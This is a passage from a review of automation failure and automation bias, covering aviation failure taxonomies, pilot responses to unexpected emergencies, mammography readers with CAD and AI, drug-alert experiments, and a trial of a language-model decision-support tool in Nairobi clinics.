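Skraaning and Jamieson also reject the broadest definition, under which any misconception about automation counts as a failure. Their taxonomy has three classes of problems that automation causes and a fourth for human and organisational problems. The examples below are accidents that Mumaw (2024) compiled in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* and that Skraaning and Jamieson classified in their reply.

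| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation loses a function, for example through a hardware or power fault | Midwest Express 490: ice on the instruments made the airspeed reading unreliable |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation works badly with other parts of the system, or outside the conditions it was designed for | Air Transat 236: an automatic system masked the failure of a component |
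| Human-automation interaction breakdown | Operators cannot tell what the automation is doing | Turkish Airlines 1951: the autothrottle wrongly entered a landing mode and reduced power |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People misuse or misunderstand the automation, often because of training, workload or policy | Eastern Air Lines 401: accidental disengagement of the automation |

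The 737 MAX belongs mainly in the second class, but the boundaries between classes are unclear. Skraaning and Jamieson list faulty sensors as systemic failures but class the iced instruments as an elementary failure, and they put the Turkish Airlines accident in both the second and third classes.

Fifteen commentaries accompanied the article. In one, Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, defended the lumberjack effect but not the narrow definition of failure. She agreed that the stuck valve at Halden was representative of many automation failures. She objected that the taxonomy mixes causes with effects and puts the blame on operators, and that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the kinds of failure in it.

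The last objection matters most for experiments, because a simple staged failure would be enough if people responded to every kind of failure in the same way. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson conceded that evidence of different responses was missing and said they were collecting it in new simulator studies.

Endsley also drew on 26 aviation accidents and incidents that Gawron listed in 2019. She counted 58% that involved people who had lost track of what was happening, and took this as proof that the problem is not an artefact of the laboratory. An accident list like this can show that the problem occurs among professionals, but not how often it occurs or whether more automation makes it worse. Erroneous inputs, as in the 737 MAX, played a part in only 8% of the cases, or about two. In 61%, complex automation logic did not perform as people expected or as the situation required,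 which also differs from an aid that simply stops.

Mumaw argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on what the interface shows the crew, both when the automation has failed and when it is performing as designed. The interface should show, among other things, the automation's goal, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. This argument fits the 737 MAX well, because the pilots could not see the signal that was driving MCAS. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that researchers should understand how automation fails before they decide how to prevent or mitigate the consequences. Designers need both kinds of knowledge, but Mumaw's list would be easier to apply to an existing cockpit.

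Cooke would study how a whole system of people and machines responds to a failure. In her view, the 737 MAX had no single point of failure, because Boeing had also failed to draw attention to the new function. She describes an experiment that bears on Endsley's objection, in which teams of three controlled a simulated drone. When part of a display failed, team members worked around it by passing each other the missing information. In other trials, one team member was an experimenter who posed as an artificial intelligence and misunderstood requests. The others could overcome this only by repeating themselves, and many gave up and missed the photograph they were supposed to take. Some thought they must be at fault. The type of failure clearly mattered here, but a broken display and a teammate who misunderstands requests differ in too many ways for the result to support any particular taxonomy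 of failures.

Chiou (2024) argues in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that the term "automation failure" directs investigators towards the technology and "human performance challenges" directs them towards the operator. Neither term makes it easier to hold companies or regulators responsible. Chiou recommends overlapping labels instead of exclusive classes. The Turkish Airlines accident supports this suggestion, since it already has two labels.

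Van Paassen and colleagues propose their own four classes of failure, based on how automation works. In a basic failure, a sensor, motor or power supply breaks. In a design-induced failure, the automation works as programmed, but in a situation its designers did not foresee. A coordination failure occurs when people and automation work from different information, or when people cannot follow what the automation is doing. In a systemic failure, several automated functions interfere with one another or compete for the operator's attention. The 737 MAX accidents contain elements of all four, so this scheme is better for tracing how an accident unfolded than for sorting accidents into groups.

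In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson revised the taxonomy and accepted that other taxonomies could be equally valid. They defended its purpose of helping researchers stage more realistic failures, and said that critics had faulted it for not serving other purposes. They observed that none of the 15 commentaries defended the usual laboratory failures as representative. This suggests that those failures may not be representative, though the journal had not asked the commentators to defend them.

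### The same emergencies, expected and unexpected

Even a realistic fault may produce an unrealistic response if the participant is waiting for it. Casner, Geven and Williams examined this in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). Eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots dealt with stalls, wind shear near the ground and engine failures on take-off in a high-fidelity simulator. The researchers presented these events both as pilots rehearse them in training and unexpectedly, in circumstances that differed from the usual drill.

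*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to familiar versions of emergencies but frequently struggled or made critical errors with unfamiliar ones. Geven attributed this to drills that leave out practice in recognising an emergency in its different forms.

The unfamiliar versions differed from the drills in both timing and circumstances, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of surprise from that of unfamiliar cues. Real emergencies usually involve both, so this limitation matters less for predicting performance in flight than for deciding how to improve training.

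Incident reports are consistent with the direction of the result, but they can't be used to estimate its size. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Burian and Barshi of 107 reports of abnormal events and emergencies. Crews dealt well with the emergencies they had trained for, but were often poorly prepared for what actually happened. Only 25 of the reports described situations that the crew handled well.

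*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) uses the FAA's definition of unexpected events as ones that surprise pilots by violating their expectations. Few laboratory failures meet that definition. Participants who know that the automation will fail at some point, even if they don't know when, are already looking for a fault and have a short list of possible faults in mind.

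Response times from such experiments are therefore likely to be too short. Responding involves noticing that something is wrong, recognising what it is, choosing an action and carrying it out, and expecting a failure speeds up at least the first two steps. Surprise may also slow people down in other ways. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who were more severely startled by simulated events reacted more slowly to sounds in a secondary task.

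FAA certification guidance quoted by Chandra and colleagues accepts a delay of three seconds between a pilot's recognition of an autopilot malfunction and the corrective action in most phases of flight, and one second in phases such as the approach, when the crew should be watching closely. In a 1997 simulator study by Beringer and Harris, 25 general aviation pilots took an average of 10.46 seconds to respond to a runaway pitch trim, and all but one took more than three. They needed another 35.4 seconds on average to pull the circuit breaker that stopped it. Beringer and Harris timed responses from the failure, whereas the delay in the guidance begins at recognition, so their results do not prove that three seconds is too short. They do show that recognition can take up much of the time available, even without the other alarms that the 737 MAX crews faced.

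Adding a fixed amount, such as five seconds, to the response time for an expected fault would not give the response time for an unexpected one. Surprise may add little delay when the fault is familiar and its cue is obvious, but when the fault is ambiguous, surprise may lead to a wrong response or none at all, rather than just a late one. Operators who expect a fault can still fail to handle it. Skraaning and Jamieson report that some Halden crews never found the remedy for the recurring stuck valve.

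When pilots expect a failure, an experiment can also hide differences between designs. If all 18 pilots respond correctly to a drill, a better warning display cannot improve their score, although it might help them a lot when they are surprised. Such an experiment could miss both the direction and the size of an effect.

Researchers can reduce the problem by staging a single failure without notice, as Molloy and Parasuraman did. But each participant can then be surprised only once, so the samples are small. If 18 pilots each faced one surprise failure and all responded correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 15%.

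## Mammogram reading in the laboratory and the clinic

Radiologists in a reading test expect to find cancer, much as pilots in a simulator expect an engine to fail. In many test sets, a third or half of the mammograms (breast X-rays) contain a cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in routine screening. Mammography is still one of the better fields for comparing laboratory and clinic, because biopsies and later screening rounds eventually reveal most of the cancers that readers missed, and large studies have measured what happens when readers get automated help.

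### The same mammograms in the clinic and in a test

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) tested whether radiologists read mammograms the same way in the laboratory and the clinic. Nine experienced radiologists reread screening mammograms that they had already read in the clinic, mixed with a second set that none of them had seen. Both sets contained more abnormal cases than normal screening does. The study compared the radiologists' laboratory decisions about which women to recall for further tests with the original clinical decisions. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there.

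The equipment may explain part of this. According to Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, Gur's readers had help from a computer in the clinic but not in the laboratory.

Soh and colleagues tried to keep the two settings as similar as possible. Ten expert readers in New South Wales each reread 200 of their own past examinations, some at their usual workplace and some in a laboratory. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with their original decisions was 0.72 at the workplace and 0.73 in the laboratory, and fell to 0.69 when readers could not see the woman's earlier mammograms. When five other readers read one set twice under identical conditions, agreement between their first and second readings was 0.77. Moving from the clinic to a test therefore changed decisions only slightly more than rereading alone did.

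In this study, readers tended to do better in the test than in the clinic, although the differences in sensitivity (the share of cancers recalled) were not significant. Soh and colleagues' choice of cases could produce this pattern by itself. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers the reader had caught and ten the reader had missed, which fixes clinical sensitivity at 50%. Readers who missed cancers partly through bad luck will catch some of them the second time, so their sensitivity should rise even if the setting makes no difference. The five other readers reached a median sensitivity of 70% on a set built this way.

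Agreement between the laboratory and the clinic also varied between individuals. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites a 2000 study by Rutter and Taplin in which radiologists' accuracy in a test correlated only weakly with their accuracy in the clinic. Individual performance on the road was similarly hard to predict in the driving studies.

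### Known cancers in normal screening work

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without cancer to the normal screening at an American hospital over nine months, all under fictitious names. One of 14 radiologists read each of them. The researchers revealed that a case was part of the study only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report, and nobody reported recognising an inserted case. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

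Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory in about three hours. They knew they were in a study.

| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

In the clinic, radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the laboratory, seven of those 15 were found by all six readers and the other eight by at least one, so all 15 were visible. Computer marks were available on the study mammograms in both the clinic and the laboratory, so their presence is unlikely to explain the difference.

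Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses to the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People who seldom find anything become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a target and stop searching sooner. Psychologists had already found the effect in untrained participants. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

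Radiologists also missed more at low prevalence. At about 1% prevalence, their miss rate was identical to that of the untrained participants, but this was 2.5 times the rate at 50% prevalence for the radiologists and 4.3 times for the untrained participants. The tasks were so different that neither the matching miss rates nor the differing ratios mean much.

A change in willingness to report cancer may not explain the whole result. In the standard model of such decisions, each mammogram produces some degree of suspicion, and the reader recalls the woman if that suspicion exceeds a threshold. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for women with and without cancer, lowering the threshold enough to cut misses from 30% to 12% would raise false positives from 20% to about 42%. False positives rose only to 27%, and the rise was not significant. The radiologists therefore seem to have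 distinguished cancers from normal tissue better in the laboratory, perhaps because they searched longer or were interrupted less.

Chance is another possibility, since the clinical miss rate is based on 50 cancers and its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 44%. If the true rate were near the bottom of that range, the threshold alone would explain nearly all of the difference. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, which Evans and colleagues cite, also found that prevalence did not affect how well radiologists distinguished the two kinds of mammogram.

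Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two phases differed in more than prevalence. They could not raise prevalence to 50% in the clinic without radiologists noticing, and testing at 1% prevalence in the laboratory would have required thousands of normal mammograms. They argue that motivation cannot explain the misses, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake.

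These studies' findings conflict on whether radiologists perform better in the clinic or in a test. A miss rate from a test is therefore a poor estimate of the clinical miss rate, even without automation.

### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that might be abnormal. American regulators approved the first such system, R2 ImageChecker, in 1998. Readers were supposed to examine the mammogram first and then look at the marks, so that the software could only add to what they found. According to the product's label, with correct use "the potential for missed lesions is not increased" (quoted in Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*).

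The software marked about 90% of cancers in one evaluation, but it also averaged two marks per case. Most marks therefore drew attention to areas without cancer, and a mammogram without marks could be reassuring.

Alberdi and colleagues studied what readers do when the software fails. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had failed to mark. The software had marked only other places in 11 of these and nothing in the other nine. Twenty British screening readers saw the cases with the software's output and recalled only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were just hard, the researchers then gave them to 19 other readers without the software, who recalled 68% of the cancers.

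| Type of case | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD | Odds of recall with CAD, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere (11) | 53% | 66% | 0.58 |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% | 0.31 |
| Normal, with marks (12) | 8% | 13% | 0.58 |
| Normal, no marks (18) | 6% | 12% | 0.47 |

(The last column is calculated from the percentages.)

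The largest drop, 25 percentage points, was for cancers with no marks at all. This is the result expected from automation bias, and it resembles the omission errors of students whose aid failed to announce an event. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may search less carefully when there are no marks, or may notice something ambiguous and take the lack of a mark to mean it is harmless. In the second case, they would be using the software to judge abnormalities, although its designers intended it only to help find them.

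The last column is a reason for caution, because it shows that readers with CAD were less likely to recall every type of case, including cancers that the software had marked correctly, where automation bias should have helped them. For almost every type, their odds of recalling a woman were roughly half those of readers without CAD. The two groups contained different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The readers with CAD may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

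Unmarked cancers still show a larger effect, with the odds of recall with CAD about a third of those without it. But experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films, and four of those six were unmarked. When these are excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it. This gives relative odds of 0.42, close to the 0.47 for correctly marked cancers. The drop in percentage points is still larger for unmarked cancers, so the evidence that missing marks were especially harmful depends partly on whether the effect is measured in odds or percentage points.

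Having the same people read mammograms with and without CAD avoids unequal groups. In an earlier British study by Taylor and colleagues, 50 readers read 180 cases, including 60 cancers, both ways, and CAD had no significant effect on average. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the data to see whether opposite effects had cancelled out in this average. They classed cancers as difficult if at least half the readers had missed them without CAD, and ranked readers by how well they had distinguished cancers from normal cases without it.

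Povyakalo and colleagues concluded that CAD helped some readers and hindered others. It raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. It lowered the sensitivity of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points on the 15 difficult cancers, most of which the software had failed to mark.

This is a good argument against trusting averages, but the evidence about the best readers is weak. The researchers identified this group of only six readers after looking at the results. They also chose them for their scores without CAD, some of which were probably partly due to luck. Without CAD, the six recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and everyone else recalled 29%. If that advantage was entirely luck, the six would have fallen to about 29% on any second reading. With CAD they fell to about 26%, so luck could account for up to three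 quarters of the loss.

### Wrong suggestions from artificial intelligence

Current systems use artificial intelligence (AI) trained on large collections of mammograms, and some give a rating as well as marking an area. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

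| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience affected accuracy considerably when the suggestion was wrong but little when it was right. Even very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more often than either of the other groups.

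The gap between the columns overstates the harm from bad advice. The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the accuracy in the left-hand column includes the benefit of correct suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of these mammograms correctly on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points rather than 60. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same recall decision.

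In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that 30% of the experiment's suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than in systems that clinics use. Radiologists who met errors that often in practice would presumably learn to distrust the system. The experiment shows that radiologists of all levels can be susceptible to wrong advice, but it does not estimate how often such advice misleads them at work.

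A newer experiment used a commercial AI system and its real mistakes. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British screening programme as they read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with it. The researchers chose the cases to include 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly flagged. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

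On the mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, however, readers did better with the AI. They correctly declined to recall 39% of these women, compared with 21% when reading alone. This may be because the system gave each flagged area a score out of 100, and a low score can reassure a reader as much as a missing flag. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers had marked as suspicious on their own. The AI gave it scores of only 10 and 35, and with that information just two readers marked it.

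Readers became less willing to recall women in both groups of cases, as in the study by Alberdi and colleagues. This helped healthy women but harmed those with cancer. All the readers worked without AI first, so seeing the cases again could also explain some of the change. But sensitivity on the missed cancers fell so far that a mild general reluctance to recall is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

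On mammograms with cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This 6% fall seems too small to explain why sensitivity almost halved. Readers may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them, which is the second explanation that Alberdi and colleagues proposed. The fixation rate cannot confirm or rule this out, because it does not measure whether readers looked at the cancer.

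In another eye-tracking study, however, 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms looked longer at the areas that contained abnormalities when they had AI (Hall, 2025, a news report). Their overall accuracy improved by one measure, but their sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly. (Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom readers do not recall.) The researchers had not filled the set with cases the AI got wrong.

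### Older computer aids in American clinics

American clinics adopted CAD widely before anyone had measured its effects on a large scale. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 screening facilities, seven of which began using CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, from 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before CAD to 4.20 after.

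Radiologists in these clinics recalled more healthy women after CAD arrived, whereas readers with CAD in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues recalled fewer than those without it, so the laboratory result did not hold in the clinics on this measure. One possible reason is that the clinics had only recently acquired the software. Another is that a radiologist who dismisses a mark on a real patient may worry about having to justify it later, a risk that readers in a test do not face.

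Lehman and colleagues examined a later period, when radiologists had more experience with CAD and most clinics had moved from film to digital images. Their 2015 study covered about 626,000 mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was nearly the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Most American clinics had bought CAD by then, but it apparently brought no benefit.

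One analysis in the study is closer to the laboratory work, as it looked at radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (an odds ratio of 0.53). If sensitivity was 87% without CAD, it would be about 78% with it. A drop is consistent with automation bias, but the confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.97, so the true effect could be very small. The radiologists may also have read with CAD at different facilities, or for different patients, than they did without it. And because the study did not separate the cancers CAD had marked from those it had missed, it cannot show that missing marks caused the drop.

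### Screening programmes with current AI

Results for newer systems are much better. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk ones. One radiologist read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest score.

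Sánchez summarises the trial's three reports. The latest, by Gommers and colleagues (2026), adds data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear mammogram.

| MASAI results | With AI | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
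| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or higher | 38 | 48 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues could therefore conclude that AI did not make interval cancers substantially more common, but they could not conclude that it reduced them.

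Screening found 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next round. Some might have grown more dangerous by then, and others might never have done any harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Germany's PRAIM study, which Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, followed 119 radiologists who screened 463,094 women in routine practice, 260,739 of them with AI support. The radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% after statistical adjustment, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. They chose when to use AI, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. The adjustment accounted for known differences between the groups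 but could have missed others.

PRAIM also provides some evidence of how radiologists respond when they disagree with the AI. The software labelled more than half of the examinations normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists received about 4,000 such alerts and changed their assessment after a little over a quarter of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also referred for further discussion about 8,000 examinations that the AI had labelled normal, and 20 of these women turned out to have cancer.

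These radiologists rejected most of the alerts and questioned thousands of normal labels, so they did not simply obey. But the 20 cancers are only the ones that somebody caught. To calculate how often radiologists overlooked a cancer because of a normal label, we would also need to know how many cancers they let through and how many they would have caught without the label. Counting the cancers they let through requires follow-up for interval cancers.

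### How a good result can hide automation bias

These programmes could succeed despite automation bias, because their results combine the effects of good and bad advice. The following invented figures for 1,000 women with cancer illustrate this.

| Invented figures | Women with cancer | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the AI marks | 900 | 720 (80%) | 810 (90%) |
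| Cancers that the AI misses | 100 | 50 (50%) | 25 (25%) |
| All cancers | 1,000 | 770 (77%) | 835 (83.5%) |

With AI, radiologists find 65 more cancers overall, an 8% improvement. A trial would show higher sensitivity and probably fewer interval cancers, since missed cancers fall from 230 to 165. But among the cancers that the AI misses, radiologists find only half as many as they would have found alone. The 25 women whose cancers go undetected as a result are worse off because of the AI, and nobody can identify them, because each case looks like an ordinary missed cancer. Without automation bias, the programme would have found 860 cancers instead of 835.

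Whether the AI improves detection overall depends on its accuracy. In this example, radiologists gain 10 percentage points on cancers that the AI marks and lose 25 on those it misses. If they kept trusting it as much, the net gain would disappear once the AI marked fewer than about 71% of cancers. That could happen if a clinic replaced its X-ray equipment or updated the software. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook such a drop in accuracy. Clauser recommends that each clinic regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases.

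Laboratory studies cannot supply the missing clinical figure, because their cases differ so much from those in screening. In the set that Alberdi and colleagues used, nine of the 27 unmarked mammograms, or one in three, contained a cancer. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, 50 of whom have cancer, and CAD leaves 10% of the cancers and 27% of the normal mammograms unmarked. At most five of the roughly 2,700 unmarked mammograms would then contain a cancer, or about one in 540.

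A radiologist in that clinic has much better reason to be reassured by a missing mark than a reader in the test did. Even without the marks, radiologists who rarely see cancer also need more evidence to report it, because of the prevalence effect. For both reasons, radiologists could be more likely to overlook a particular unmarked cancer in the clinic than in the laboratory. However, test readers did not know that their set was unusual, so they may have relied on the marks as much as they would have at work.

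Either way, far fewer women would be affected in the clinic, because the software failed to mark two thirds of the cancers in the experiment but only a tenth in this example. If readers' sensitivity on unmarked cancers fell by 25 percentage points, as it did in the experiment, overall sensitivity would fall by only 2.5 points, before counting any benefit from correct marks. Even Lehman and colleagues' very large study could not reliably detect a difference of that size.

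Researchers could test for automation bias directly in a randomised trial by running the AI on the control group's mammograms without showing anyone the result, then comparing how many of the cancers the AI missed were found in each group. MASAI had roughly 400 cancers in each group, so if the AI missed one in ten, there would be only about 40 per group to compare. A single radiologist read most of the lower-risk examinations in the AI group, while two read them in the control group, so a lower detection rate in the AI group could come from losing the second reader instead of from automation bias. A clearer test would keep the number of readers the same and vary only whether they see the AI's output.

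## Wrong advice from clinical decision support

Mammography software is one kind of clinical decision support, which includes any program that advises clinicians about individual patients. A more familiar kind is the drug alert, which appears when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because the patient has an allergy or takes another medicine. Experiments suggest that clinicians trust such advice too much, but in practice they dismiss much of it.

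### An experiment with faulty drug alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student worked through nine written cases on a simulated prescribing system, entering the requested medicines. One medicine in each case was dangerous for that patient, and the students were supposed to leave it out.

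In three cases the system gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In three it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In the other three it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the drug reference built into the system.

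| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine prescribed (omission error) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Safe medicine left out (commission error) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Both kinds of automation bias appear in the right-hand column. The commission rate is almost the same as in Skitka's experiment, where students followed 65% of wrong instructions, but the tasks differed too much for the similarity to be meaningful. Omission errors rose less, because the students missed half of the dangerous prescriptions even without alerts. The faulty system raised that rate by 29 percentage points.

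False alerts may have caused part of that increase. Whenever the system missed the dangerous medicine, it also gave a false alert about a different one. A student who believed this alert might have stopped looking for other errors, especially after noticing that each case contained only one. A system that missed the medicine without giving a false alert might have done less harm.

Correct alerts prevented about 43 errors of either kind per 100 cases, while wrong ones added about 86. If students had responded the same way whatever the error rate, the system would have reduced errors overall if it had been wrong in fewer than a third of cases. This calculation gives equal weight to omitting a safe medicine and prescribing a dangerous one, which often understates the benefit of the alerts.

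Neither longer cases nor interruptions significantly changed automation bias. In the gauge-monitoring experiments, people neglected the automation only when they had other tasks, but these students showed the bias with a single task. The interruptions were mild, since each case had only one and the half-finished order stayed on the screen. Lyell and colleagues warn that the experiment cannot show how common automation bias is in clinics, where errors have consequences and many prescribers are more experienced.

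### Wrong readings and wrong diagnoses

In an earlier experiment, which Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti published in 2003, doctors in training who were not cardiologists read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with and without the computer interpretation that most machines now produce. When the interpretation was wrong, the doctors agreed with it 68% of the time if they had seen it and made the same mistake 35% of the time if they had not. About half of their agreement was therefore error they would have made anyway, which a study without a comparison group would have attributed to the computer.

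Wrong readings also mislead clinicians at work. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link et al., 2023) cites a clinical study of electrocardiograms on which the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with anticoagulants and heart rhythm drugs. A quarter is much less than the 68% found in the laboratory, but the laboratory figure covers many kinds of finding, some probably harder to check than atrial fibrillation. Clinicians at work can also examine the patient and look up earlier recordings. The direction of the effect is harder to establish, because nobody knows how many of these clinicians would have made the same mistake without the computer.

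In a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

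The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice was sometimes flawed scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups had error-free advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group's first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

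Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on people who read a wrong recommendation could therefore be larger. But like the mammography experiment with wrong suggestions, the trial had no group without advice, so it doesn't show how much worse wrong advice is than none.

### Overridden drug alerts and reports to the regulator

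In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The range is wide because systems differ in how readily they produce alerts, and studies differ in which alerts they count. By contrast, the students in the prescribing experiment overrode correct alerts in only 8% of cases.

Clinicians are often right to override an alert. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that American outpatient clinicians overrode just over half of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show how often clinicians were right to reject an alert, and it doesn't include dangerous prescriptions that triggered no alert.

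Reports of safety events may also contain evidence of automation bias. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 events involving medical devices that use machine learning, reported to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2015 and 2021. They attributed 93% to the device, most often to problems with the data it received, and 7% to the way people used it. About 16% of all events caused harm, but problems of use were about four times as likely to cause harm as problems with the device.

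These percentages imply about 19 problems of use, of which roughly ten caused harm. As with pilots' incident reports, the small number does not show that misuse is rare. A clinician who accepts a plausible wrong result may never discover the mistake, or may discover it but see it as an error of judgement rather than a device fault to report. Underreporting may also explain the higher rate of harm, because people are more likely to look into how someone used a device after a patient has been hurt.

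### A language model in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model, GPT-4o, to check the record of each visit as the clinician writes it. A green mark means the tool has found no problem. A yellow mark means it has advice the clinician may choose to read. A red mark opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but may then disregard.

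*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the decision support tool. The study covered 39,849 visits according to its summary, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

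| Visits with a clinically meaningful error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

(The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and cover the main study period, from March.)

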